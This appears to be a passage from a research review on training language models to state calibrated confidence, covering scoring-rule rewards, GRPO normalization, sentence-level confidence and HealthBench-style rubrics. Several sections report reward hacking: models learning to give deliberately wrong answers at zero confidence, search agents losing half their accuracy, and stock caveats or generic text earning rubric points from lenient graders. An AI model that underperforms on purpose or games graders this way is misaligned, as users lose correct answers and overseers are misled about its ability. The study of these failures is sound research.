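The theory predicts that some rewards will teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues tested this mainly on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the model's accuracy, split by difficulty, on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
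| Combined Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score or the log score alone, accuracy was almost exactly zero on all four datasets in the study. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, compared with the correctness-only model. We would expect this pattern if the model gives up on the questions it is least likely to get right. A developer who looked only at easy questions might have missed how large the drop was on hard ones.

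Theory predicted the results on the other datasets less well, and those results show that a bad reward can look harmless on one dataset and ruin the model on another. On BigMath, a maths set, the doubled penalty made almost no difference, even though the model solved only about a third of the hard problems and would have earned more reward by giving up on many of them. On DeepMath, a harder maths set, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, including on easy problems that the correctness-only model solved 53% of the time.

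Most models trained with sound rewards stayed within a few points of the correctness-only model's accuracy. But accuracy on DeepMath fell by 13 to 20 points under the reward that gives equal weight to all readers' thresholds. The loss wasn't concentrated on hard problems, so it doesn't look like selective failure. This reward satisfies every condition in the theory but was evidently hard to train on.

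### The cost in accuracy

Several other groups have compared the combined Brier reward with a correctness-only reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared them on maths. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covered both maths and programming, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used models that could search for information before answering. "NQ" in the table stands for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

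| Study | Model | Test | Correctness only | Combined Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Eight maths sets | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Six maths sets | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Six maths sets | 59.5% | 52.1% |
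| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five maths sets | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Programming | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, search | NQ | 43.1% | 22.3% |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, search | NQ | 45.7% | 28.5% |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, search | NQ | 61.1% | 65.2% |

The differences range from a 4-point gain to a 21-point loss. The choice of model doesn't explain them, since Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the combined reward in one maths study and 4 points worse in another.

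Some of the losses are also less certain than they look. The largest maths loss that Ma and colleagues report is on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, where accuracy was 40.0% with the correctness-only reward and 32.8% with the combined one. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Across all five maths sets, the loss is 3.9 points, but it falls to 0.9 if the correctness-only model must also state its confidence.

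The losses with search are too large to dismiss this way. It is also unclear whether they would persist in models with more than 8 billion parameters, the largest size in the table.

### When accuracy and calibration pull apart

Part of the explanation may be that a single reward covers both the answer and the stated confidence. Suppose two responses to a question reach the right answer by the same sound reasoning, but one states 90% confidence and the other states 40%. The combined reward is 0.99 for the first and 0.64 for the second. If these two make up the group, the second is below average, so the update makes all of its text less likely, including the sound reasoning.

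Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this conflict. For an overconfident model, the gradients for accuracy and calibration, which are the directions in which to move the parameters to raise each reward fastest, point partly in opposite directions. The proof assumes that the model's confident responses are right more often than its doubtful ones. Making right responses more likely therefore also raises the average confidence, which is already too high. Making confident responses less likely lowers it, but also makes many right answers less likely. The combined reward is still highest when the model is both accurate and calibrated, but the updates for accuracy and calibration can interfere with each other during training.

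DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) splits each response into two parts. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for calibration. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the success rate of its group. If six of eight responses are right and the weights are equal, the target is 87.5% for a right response and 37.5% for a wrong one. Including the group's success rate makes the target vary less than the response's own result would alone.

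With DCPO, Qwen3-8B solved 60.8% of the problems across the five maths sets, about the same as with the correctness-only reward, and its ECE was 0.13. Without the split, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.26. However, Wang and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained the same model with DCPO and with RLCR. Accuracy was 64.7% with DCPO and 65.3% with RLCR. RLCR also had the higher AUROC (0.82 against 0.78), although DCPO's ECE was slightly lower.

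DCPO also penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and target, which isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. In the example with six right responses out of eight, a model that couldn't tell which ones were right should state 75%. It would get a higher reward by stating 87.5%, because that exactly matches the target for the six right responses.

Lee and Lee keep a single reward but ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They penalize right answers when the two confidences disagree and wrong answers when the reasoning confidence is high. On the Llama model, this raised accuracy to 56.7%, from 52.1% with the combined reward alone, recovering more than half of the lost accuracy. It also lowered ECE from 0.29 to 0.25. This reward isn't proper either. The model can reduce the added penalties by understating both confidences,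 so it maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence somewhat below its true chance of being right.

### Agents that search before answering

The largest losses come from agents, which are models that can use tools. Xuan and colleagues first checked how tools affect confidence, using questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong both with and without tools. On NQ, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without tools and 95% after it had learned to search by reinforcement learning. Running code had the opposite effect, lowering confidence in wrong answers on the 2024 AIME from 97% to 87%. They attribute the difference to the fact that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

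They then trained the search agents with the combined Brier reward. On NQ, the 3-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.09, down from 0.53 with the correctness-only reward, and an AUROC of 0.94, up from 0.60. But its accuracy was about half as high. A model that often gives up can do very well on both measures, because a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated and very easy to tell from a right one. Xuan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to reward hacking.

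This does not contradict the proof that failing never scores better than an honest attempt under the combined reward, because these models start out overconfident. The average reward is p² − (q − p)², where q is the stated confidence and p is the true chance of being correct, so it is negative whenever q is more than twice p. A model that always states 95% therefore loses reward, on average, on every question where its chance is below 47.5%. The model could avoid this loss by stating a lower confidence or by giving up, and it may learn to give up first.

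This explanation would fit the result for the 7-billion-parameter agent. With the correctness-only reward, it was the most accurate of the three on NQ, at 61%, so it probably faced fewer such questions, and the combined reward did not lower its accuracy there. But the explanation can't be complete. Before training, the model that Damani and colleagues used was also very overconfident and right less than half the time on HotpotQA, yet it learned to answer well.

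Xuan and colleagues propose a margin between right and wrong answers. With two positive weights, a and b, their reward is:

- for a right answer, 1 + a(1 − (1 − q)²)
- for a wrong answer, −bq²

The least confident right answer now earns 1, while a wrong answer can't earn more than 0. The reward is proper only if a and b are equal, because the slope condition from the theory fails otherwise. If they are equal, the reward is a rescaled version of the combined one with a smaller Brier penalty. Setting both to ½ gives the same incentives as c − ⅓(q − c)², which Xuan and colleagues also tested. Under that reward, a model that always states 95% gets a negative average reward only when its chance of being right is below about 23%, so it has much less incentive to give up.

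Both versions restored accuracy. On NQ, the 3-billion-parameter agent reached 45.5% with the margin reward and 44.5% with the lighter penalty. Its ECE was about 0.30 in both cases, which is better than the correctness-only agent's 0.53 but still very poor. The margin protects accuracy by making calibration a smaller part of the reward, and in this experiment calibration was worse as a result.

### How normalization rewards exaggeration

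Most of these experiments use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Its standard form divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division can turn a proper reward into one that favours exaggeration.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two responses state probabilities of 60% and 80%. Both are off by 10 points, so a training update based on the Brier score should favour neither.

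- If the event happens, the rewards are −0.16 for the 60% response and −0.04 for the 80% response. After subtracting the average, these become −0.06 and +0.06.
- If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.64, which become +0.14 and −0.14.

The 80% response gains 0.06 with probability 70% and loses 0.14 with probability 30%, so the gains and losses cancel on average. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.06 if the event happens and 0.14 if it doesn't, turns every difference into +1 or −1. The 80% response then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average, and the 60% response scores −0.4.

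The division removes the larger penalty for overconfidence when the event doesn't happen, leaving only information about which response did better. The higher prediction does better 70% of the time, so the model's predictions keep rising towards the maximum. For an event with a chance below 50%, they fall towards the minimum.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event, using the log score. With the division, the model ended up at the lowest or highest available probability for every kind of event, and its ECE was 0.24. Without it, the ECE was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy hardly differed (67% and 68%). They calculated the same bias for the Brier score but trained only with the log score.

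In these experiments every response in a group predicts the same event, whereas some responses to a factual question can be right and others wrong. This difference may matter less than it seems. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each maths question, 61% of the responses were to questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so all the responses in those groups shared one outcome. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out the division, which is an easy precaution.

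### Confidence levels that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3-8B and two other models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most of the wrong answers also came with high confidence.

If a model states 20% in one response out of 1,000, a group of 16 responses will contain that value less than 2% of the time. Most groups therefore have no low-confidence response to compare with the overconfident ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the change in each confidence value's probability is limited by how often the model already states that value. A model that nearly always states 95% therefore moves away from 95% very slowly, even if it loses a lot of reward by stating it.

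Qwen3-8B's ECE fell during RLCR training, but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted its stated confidence between a few high values, which was enough to correct the average. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder MinervaMath than on Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to add supervised training before reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates prepared examples. Each example is one of the model's own responses with a new confidence, halfway between the response's result (1 or 0) and the model's success rate on that question. Every confidence level appears equally often, so the model gets used to stating low values. The model imitates the reasoning only in correct responses. The table shows averages over eight maths sets, with and without this supervised training.

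| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy with warm-up | ECE with warm-up | AUROC with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.17 | 0.81 | 67.6% | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 64.8% | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Two other methods also improved. Changes were larger on hard problems than on average. For example, DCPO's ECE on MinervaMath fell from 0.29 to 0.09. The warm-up alone gave an accuracy of only 58.5% and an ECE of 0.14, so it doesn't replace reinforcement learning.

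Despite the lack of low values, RLCR without the warm-up still reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the test sets, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. A warm-up can also help without giving the model practice with low numbers. The one that Damani and colleagues used on maths raised AUROC by even more, from 0.67 to 0.78, and its 500 examples contained written analyses of possible errors but no confidence scores.

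## Training experiments that score uncertainty expressed in sentences

A single probability can't show which claims in a longer answer are doubtful. Researchers have scored the doubt expressed in longer texts by fact-checking each sentence, testing what a reader learns from the text, and comparing the stated doubt with how much the model's answers vary across repeated attempts.

### A confidence score for every sentence

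*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. In one example about stiff person syndrome, a rare autoimmune disorder, the trained model gave 8 to a correct description of the symptoms and 2 to the false sentence that doctors commonly treat the disorder with antibiotics.

During training, a language model with search results or other evidence gives each sentence a factual score f between 0 and 1. If c is the stated confidence, rescaled to the same range, the reward is built on

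f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

averaged over the sentences. This is the log score, except that f can take values between 0 and 1 because a sentence can be partly right. A confidence of 5 is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that half the sentence is certainly wrong, or that all of it has an even chance of being right.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions covering about 6,300 topics that people had asked chatbots about. They used two training methods. One was GRPO, with a frozen copy of the model as the fact checker. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to produce the preferred one. Both responses in a pair contained the same sentences but stated different confidences. The preferred response's confidences matched a fact check by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other's were random and wrong.

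The table shows how well Llama rated the sentences in a fixed text. Rank correlation measures whether sentences with higher confidence are also more factual. A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the same order. LUQ, the strongest earlier method, samples several responses and measures how much they agree.

| Method | ECE, chatbot topics | Rank correlation | ECE, biographies | Rank correlation |
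|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Imitating examples only | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The untrained model's confidence barely distinguished true sentences from false ones, even though its ECE on chatbot topics was only 0.06. After training, the models ranked sentences about as well as LUQ, were much better calibrated than LUQ, and ran about 20 times faster because they didn't need extra samples. The scoring rule also affected calibration. On chatbot topics, GRPO reached an ECE of 0.09 with a squared penalty and 0.11 with the plain distance between confidence and factual score.

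However, the reward can favor a deliberately false sentence over an uncertain one that is probably true. Tan and colleagues list it among the methods that treat accuracy as secondary to calibration. The published code rescales the log score and adds a small bonus for factual content. Under that formula, a sentence that is 70% likely to be true and has an honest confidence rating of 7 receives about 28.6 on average, while a deliberately false sentence rated 0 receives 31.6.

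A model could also raise its reward by writing only what it is sure of. Two true sentences at full confidence average 33.1, and adding the 70% sentence lowers the average to 31.6. If the model left that sentence out, the reader would lose a claim that was probably true.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of such behaviour and found none. After GRPO, Llama's responses averaged 131 words, compared with 134 before training, and their factual score was 0.73, compared with 0.72. These results are more reassuring about the trained model than about the reward, because training lasted a single pass through the data and included a penalty for drifting from the original model. With longer training, a model might learn to exploit the loophole.

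### When the fact checker is wrong

To test GPT-4o as their fact checker, Zhang and colleagues had two people check 312 sentences. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.88 with the people's average scores, close to the 0.91 correlation between the two people. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a checker that is consistently too strict, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the correlation.

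Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 was a very strict fact-checker. They had another model write 100 claims about 20 people and had Sonnet compare each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted. Meyer and colleagues checked these by hand and found that 15 were either supported by the article or impossible to settle from it. Training on labels like these would teach a model to doubt true statements.

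Training can still work with a weak checker. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B itself instead of GPT-4o to produce the DPO labels, ECE on chatbot topics rose from 0.05 to 0.10, still less than half of LUQ's. A model with good average calibration can also make serious errors on individual claims. In a reply about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court ruling on expert testimony, the trained model gave a score of 8 to the claim that the ruling assigned the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of court-appointed scientists, when it actually assigned that job to the trial judge.

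### Rewarding what a reader learns

An older approach scores a text by its effect on readers instead of scoring each sentence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer.

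Suppose a reader will have to say whether the small-town bridge from the earlier examples opened in the 1910s, 1920s, 1930s or 1940s. She knows nothing about it and gives each decade 25%. The model's information supports 70% for the 1930s, 20% for the 1920s and 5% for each of the others, and these are the true chances. Here is how four made-up texts would do:

| Text | Reader's forecast for the 1930s | Average log score |
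|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the date | 25% | −1.39 |
| "Records are incomplete, so the date is uncertain." | 25% | −1.39 |
| "Probably the 1930s (70%), possibly the 1920s (20%)." | 70% | −0.87 |
| "It opened in the 1930s." | 97% | −1.40 |

The vague hedge doesn't change her forecast, so it scores the same as saying nothing. The specific hedge improves the score by 0.52. The flat assertion scores slightly worse than saying nothing, even though it is right 70% of the time, because it leads her to assign only 1% probability to each of the other decades.

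This reward also discourages a model from dropping its uncertain claims. A text that omits the date gains nothing, so a model that has any information about the date does better by sharing it with suitable doubt. However, the reward only covers claims that someone asks about. Band and colleagues built each training example from one existing question and answer, and turned the question into a request for a paragraph. A confident mistake about something else in the paragraph would not lower the reward unless it affected the reader's answer.

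Before reinforcement learning, the model needs training in how to express doubt. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs from Llama 2 7B for each request and had another language model merge them into a summary. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary expressed matching levels of confidence in each, in numbers or in words. They trained Llama to imitate the summaries, then used the forecasts of a simulated reader to train it with reinforcement learning.

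The resulting model was significantly better calibrated than versions of Llama trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This held when people read the texts, which matters because the definition of calibration depends on the reader, and a text that leaves a simulated reader 70% confident could leave a person 95% confident.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, simplified the reader's forecast to a decision to accept or reject an answer. They took 10,000 trivia questions and sampled ten responses to each from Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. A second copy of Mistral acted as the listener. They then ranked the possible results for preference training:

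- best: the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one
- worse: the listener rejects a right answer
- worst: the listener accepts a wrong answer

The listener was supposed to judge only how confident a response sounded, but its own knowledge of the question affected its judgments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder, which left cues such as tone, detail and invented memories. When asked about a film, for example, models without this training sometimes supported their answer with a story about having seen it in a cinema.

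Training raised the AUROC of the simulated listener's judgements by an average of 20.7 percentage points across three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In a test with 100 trivia questions, human listeners also accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones.

The ranking does little to encourage better answers, because a wrong answer that the listener rejects counts as much as a right answer that the listener accepts, and more than a right answer that sounds doubtful. The trained models also abstained more often when they were likely to be wrong, so the listener may have accepted fewer wrong answers partly because the models gave fewer of them. Abstaining is useful, but it isn't the same as expressing doubt in an answer.

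### Matching the model's own uncertainty

The rewards described so far compare the model's words with the truth. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), from Yale and Google, instead compare the model's words mainly with its own uncertainty. They call a model faithful if the confidence it states matches the confidence implied by its behaviour. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

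To measure the model's confidence in a sentence, they sample its answer to the same question many times (20 extra times in tests) and have another language model judge whether each sample agrees with the sentence. If 14 of 20 samples agree and six contradict it, the measured confidence is 70%. The main reward, with a weight of 12, is the average of 1 − (c − g)² over the sentences, where c is the stated confidence and g is the measured confidence. The rewards for a correct answer and for a good Brier score against the truth each have a weight of 1, and the remaining rewards are for following the format.

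The metacognitive feedback comes on top of this. After each response, the model rates from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidence matches its real confidence. The training program compares this rating with the share of sentences in which the stated and measured confidence are less than 10 points apart. If the difference between the rating and the share is d, then

Z = 1 − d²

When a response is more faithful than its group's average, the program multiplies the response's advantage from faithfulness by 1 + Z. If three of four sentences are within 10 points, a self-rating of 0.75 is exactly right and doubles the advantage, while a self-rating of 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75.

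Limiting the bonus to above-average responses prevents a model from earning it by stating its confidence badly and then correctly rating itself as bad. When Liu and colleagues replaced the faithfulness reward with a reward for accurate self-ratings, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 21% of questions correctly, compared with 41% under their multiplier.

Four models were trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, and tested on ten datasets. The scores below are 1 minus the average gap between stated and measured confidence, where the average gives equal weight to all levels of measured confidence. A perfect score is 1, and a model whose stated confidence is unrelated to its measured confidence scores about 0.5. The "templates" column shows results for an earlier method that trains models to put standard hedges before their answers.

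| Model | Before | Templates | Training without feedback | With feedback | With feedback, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Liu and colleagues report that the feedback improves results by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which got slightly worse when trained without the feedback. For the other three models, the gain was 0.07, or about 9%. Training without the feedback also often produced gibberish after an improperly closed confidence tag, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner formatting.

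The models did well across a wide range of datasets, but they had trained on examples from all ten before the reinforcement learning. In this warm-up, each model imitated 200 of its own responses from each dataset, labelled with their measured confidence. Without the warm-up, Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.69 instead of 0.83, although Llama's average fell much less.

### Consistent but wrong

A statement of confidence can be faithful but badly miscalibrated. Suppose the bridge opened in 1934, but the model learned the wrong date and answers 1931 in all 20 samples. Its measured confidence is 100%, so "It definitely opened in 1931" is faithful. But if answers that are the same in every sample are right 80% of the time, a calibrated model would express 80% confidence.

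Under the weights that Liu and colleagues chose, the best confidence to state for such an answer is (12 × 100% + 1 × 80%)/13, or about 98%, so the small reward for matching the truth barely lowers it from 100%. A faithful statement can also be too doubtful, as when 60% of the samples give 1931 but answers with that much support are usually right.

Shared errors of this kind are common enough to matter. Meyer and colleagues gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then sampled three more answers to each question. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong and repeated its mistake in all three samples on four of them. Sonnet got eight wrong and did the same on two. Agreement between samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. The models' stated confidence did much better, at 0.96 and 0.94, without any special training.

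This result weakens the case for training a model to match its own consistency, because consistency was less informative than the uncertainty the models already expressed. But three samples give a much coarser measure of consistency than 20, and there were very few errors to distinguish from correct answers. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B may also have more to gain from this training.

In Liu and colleagues' results, greater faithfulness didn't always come with confidence that better matched the truth. With the feedback, Llama's faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.84, but the Brier score of its measured confidence worsened from 0.20 to 0.26. For Qwen3-8B, both improved.

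Faithfulness is still worth having. A model that gives five different dates in five attempts, each time in a tone of certainty, misleads readers, and measuring this doesn't require an answer key. But a faithful model's wording only shows how consistent its answers are, and readers also need to know how often its consistent answers are right.

### What "likely" means

Numbers are easy to score but awkward to read after every sentence, so Liu and colleagues trained their models with numbers and converted these into words afterwards. They took two existing collections of people's ratings of the probability that various phrases convey, averaged the ratings for each phrase, and sorted the phrases into bands 5 percentage points wide. For each sentence, they gave another language model 20 phrases from the band matching the sentence's number and instructed it to rewrite the sentence for the intended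 audience without adding or removing facts.

This is more flexible than training a model on fixed phrases, which can produce awkward answers. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, a model trained on fixed phrases replied that the producer was "quite likely" unknown to it. Three graduate students compared the two methods on 120 examples and preferred the rewritten text for naturalness 98% of the time and for helpfulness 95%.

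Their preferences don't show whether readers inferred the intended probability from the words. In the main evaluation, a language model rated how confident each sentence sounded, after Liu and colleagues had checked that its ratings agreed with people's. An average rating also doesn't show how much readers disagree. Suppose half of readers take a phrase to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%, for an average of 70%. If the claim has a 70% chance of being true, each reader's forecast is off by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to the average Brier penalty. Giving every answer the same confidence added the same amount in the earlier example of ten answers.

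Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the numbers. Band and colleagues use a reward that falls when a misleading phrase worsens the reader's forecast. The model can therefore learn which phrases lead to better forecasts, but only from the reader it trains with.

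## Rubrics that give points for acknowledging uncertainty or missing information

When a question has no single correct answer to score a model's confidence against, developers can still reward doubt by giving points for specific behaviour, such as noticing that the question leaves out something important. This only works if the grader can tell the behaviour apart from text that merely resembles it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where several research groups train or test their models on OpenAI's HealthBench.

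### How HealthBench scores a response

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message that the tested model has to answer. Some users are members of the public and others are health professionals. The project's 262 physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. Thirty-four "consensus" criteria recur across conversations, and 3,671 conversations include at least one.

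Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring:

1. The grader decides whether the response meets each criterion.
2. A program adds up the points for all the criteria that the response meets, including the negative ones.
3. It divides this total by the sum of the positive points.
4. It replaces any result below 0 with 0.

This is a weighted sum, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes as the usual form of a rubric reward. Mahmoud and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which also gives points for every error that a response avoids. In the earlier chest-pain example, "I can't be certain, so please consult a doctor" earned 4 of 12 points under their formula. It earns 0 of 8 under HealthBench's formula. "That's heartburn, give him an antacid" also scores 0 under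 HealthBench's formula, because step 4 raises its −4 to 0. Apart from this floor, the two formulas always rank the responses to a question in the same order.

Two of HealthBench's seven conversation themes cover uncertainty and missing information. "Responding under uncertainty" tests whether the model expresses doubt when the case is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak, and "Context-seeking" tests whether it asks for important details that are missing.

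In one conversation, the user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give any more information. Ravichandran and colleagues list two criteria for the response, worth 5 points each. One is "Use appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas". The other requires the response to answer the query and recommend professional advice. They tested DR. INFO, a clinical assistant developed by their company, Synduct. It replied that it couldn't make a diagnosis from so little information, mentioned causes ranging from dehydration to infections, and advised seeing a professional. The reply earned all 10 points.

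The reply is reasonable, since the user had ruled out further questions. But it would fit almost any question about a headache, including one with a full medical history. The explanation for the second 5 points covers only the professional advice, not whether the reply answered the query.

### Which kind of uncertainty?

HealthBench can separate these situations because a group of physicians labelled some of the users' messages as involving reducible uncertainty, only irreducible uncertainty or none. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare how often physicians disagree. A message with both kinds of uncertainty counts as reducible, which makes sense because asking a question would still help. *ClinAlign* also has three categories, but its third is "sufficient information", which means that the message includes the key details needed for safe and effective guidance. If experts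 disagree about the best treatment for a fully described patient, the message would count as irreducible uncertainty in HealthBench but could count as sufficient information in *ClinAlign*. Developers who use such labels to reward doubt should therefore check what they mean.

Physicians agree more about hedging than about missing information. When two or more judged whether a response met a consensus criterion, they disagreed in 19.2% of cases under the hedging theme, the lowest rate of the seven themes, and in 30.0% under context-seeking, the highest. This adds to the earlier evidence that points for spotting a missing fact make a noisy reward.

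GPT-5 scored 0.46, GPT-5.1 0.40 and GPT-5.2 0.42 on the 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected as especially hard, according to figures Ravichandran and colleagues compiled in February 2026. They report 0.68 for their own system, DR. INFO, which looks up medical sources before answering. These scores don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, and they average over all seven themes, so they are weak evidence of how well any model handles uncertainty. OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional (2026), which uses real chats with clinicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that evaluations of leading models now penalize longer answers on HealthBench, which should reduce the benefit of padding.

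### One question with and without a missing fact

A made-up example shows how much the wording of a criterion matters. Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 100 mg twice a day, and patients with poor kidney function should get half that. A nurse asks what dose to give a 78-year-old woman. In one version of the question, the nurse doesn't mention the patient's kidney function, and in the other, the nurse says it is normal.

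Suppose the first rubric is the same for both versions and gives 5 points for stating the standard dose and 3 points for "acknowledges uncertainty". A model could then reply, "100 mg twice a day. Every patient is different, so please check with a pharmacist." The stock caveat earns the 3 points in both versions, even though only one version leaves out information.

The rewritten rubric keeps the 5 points for the standard dose and changes the rest:

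- If kidney function is missing, a reply gets 3 points for naming it as missing and saying that poor function would halve the dose.
- If kidney function is given, a reply loses 3 points for adding a stock caveat or asking about the kidneys anyway.

A conditional reply would be "100 mg twice a day if her kidneys work normally, or 50 mg twice a day if they don't. Do you have a recent kidney test?" The table shows the points for four ways of answering the two versions.

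| How the model answers | First rubric, fact missing | First rubric, fact given | Total | Rewritten, fact missing | Rewritten, fact given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose only, both times | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Stock caveat, both times | 8 | 8 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Conditional reply, both times | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Conditional reply only when the fact is missing | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 13 |

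Under the first rubric, the model that adjusts how much uncertainty it expresses to the question scores 3 points lower than the one that always adds a stock caveat. Under the rewritten rubric, it gets all 13 available points, and the model that always adds the caveat scores lowest.

The rewrite needs both changes because GRPO only compares responses to the same question. Without the penalty, the stock caveat and the plain dose would both earn 5 points when the fact is given, so training would not push the model to drop the caveat. If the penalty were added but "acknowledges uncertainty" still earned 3 points, the stock caveat would earn as much as the conditional reply when the fact is missing, so training would not push the model to say what is missing.

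The penalty also has to be narrow, because a rubric that penalized every caveat would teach the model to leave out useful ones, such as a warning that the patient might be taking another drug that interacts with this one. A model could also try to earn the 3 points by listing every fact that might matter for any drug. Requiring it to say how the missing fact changes the dose makes this harder, but not impossible.

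### Points for content that isn't there

The rewritten rubric also fails if the grader counts the stock caveat as naming the missing fact. Fan and Yoon found in *MetaRubric* (October 2026) that graders often make this kind of mistake. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the grader still awards the points.

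To measure how common this is, they had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. One version removed everything that met a particular criterion but kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. Two smaller OpenAI models, which had served as graders in training, then scored the edited responses.

| Grader | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without generic statements |
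|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, responses lost their points only 18% of the time when the required content was deleted, compared with 7% when generic statements were deleted. Some responses may have kept their points because the edits were incomplete. Even so, the gap is worryingly small for a grader whose scores are meant to be used to train a model on what to include.

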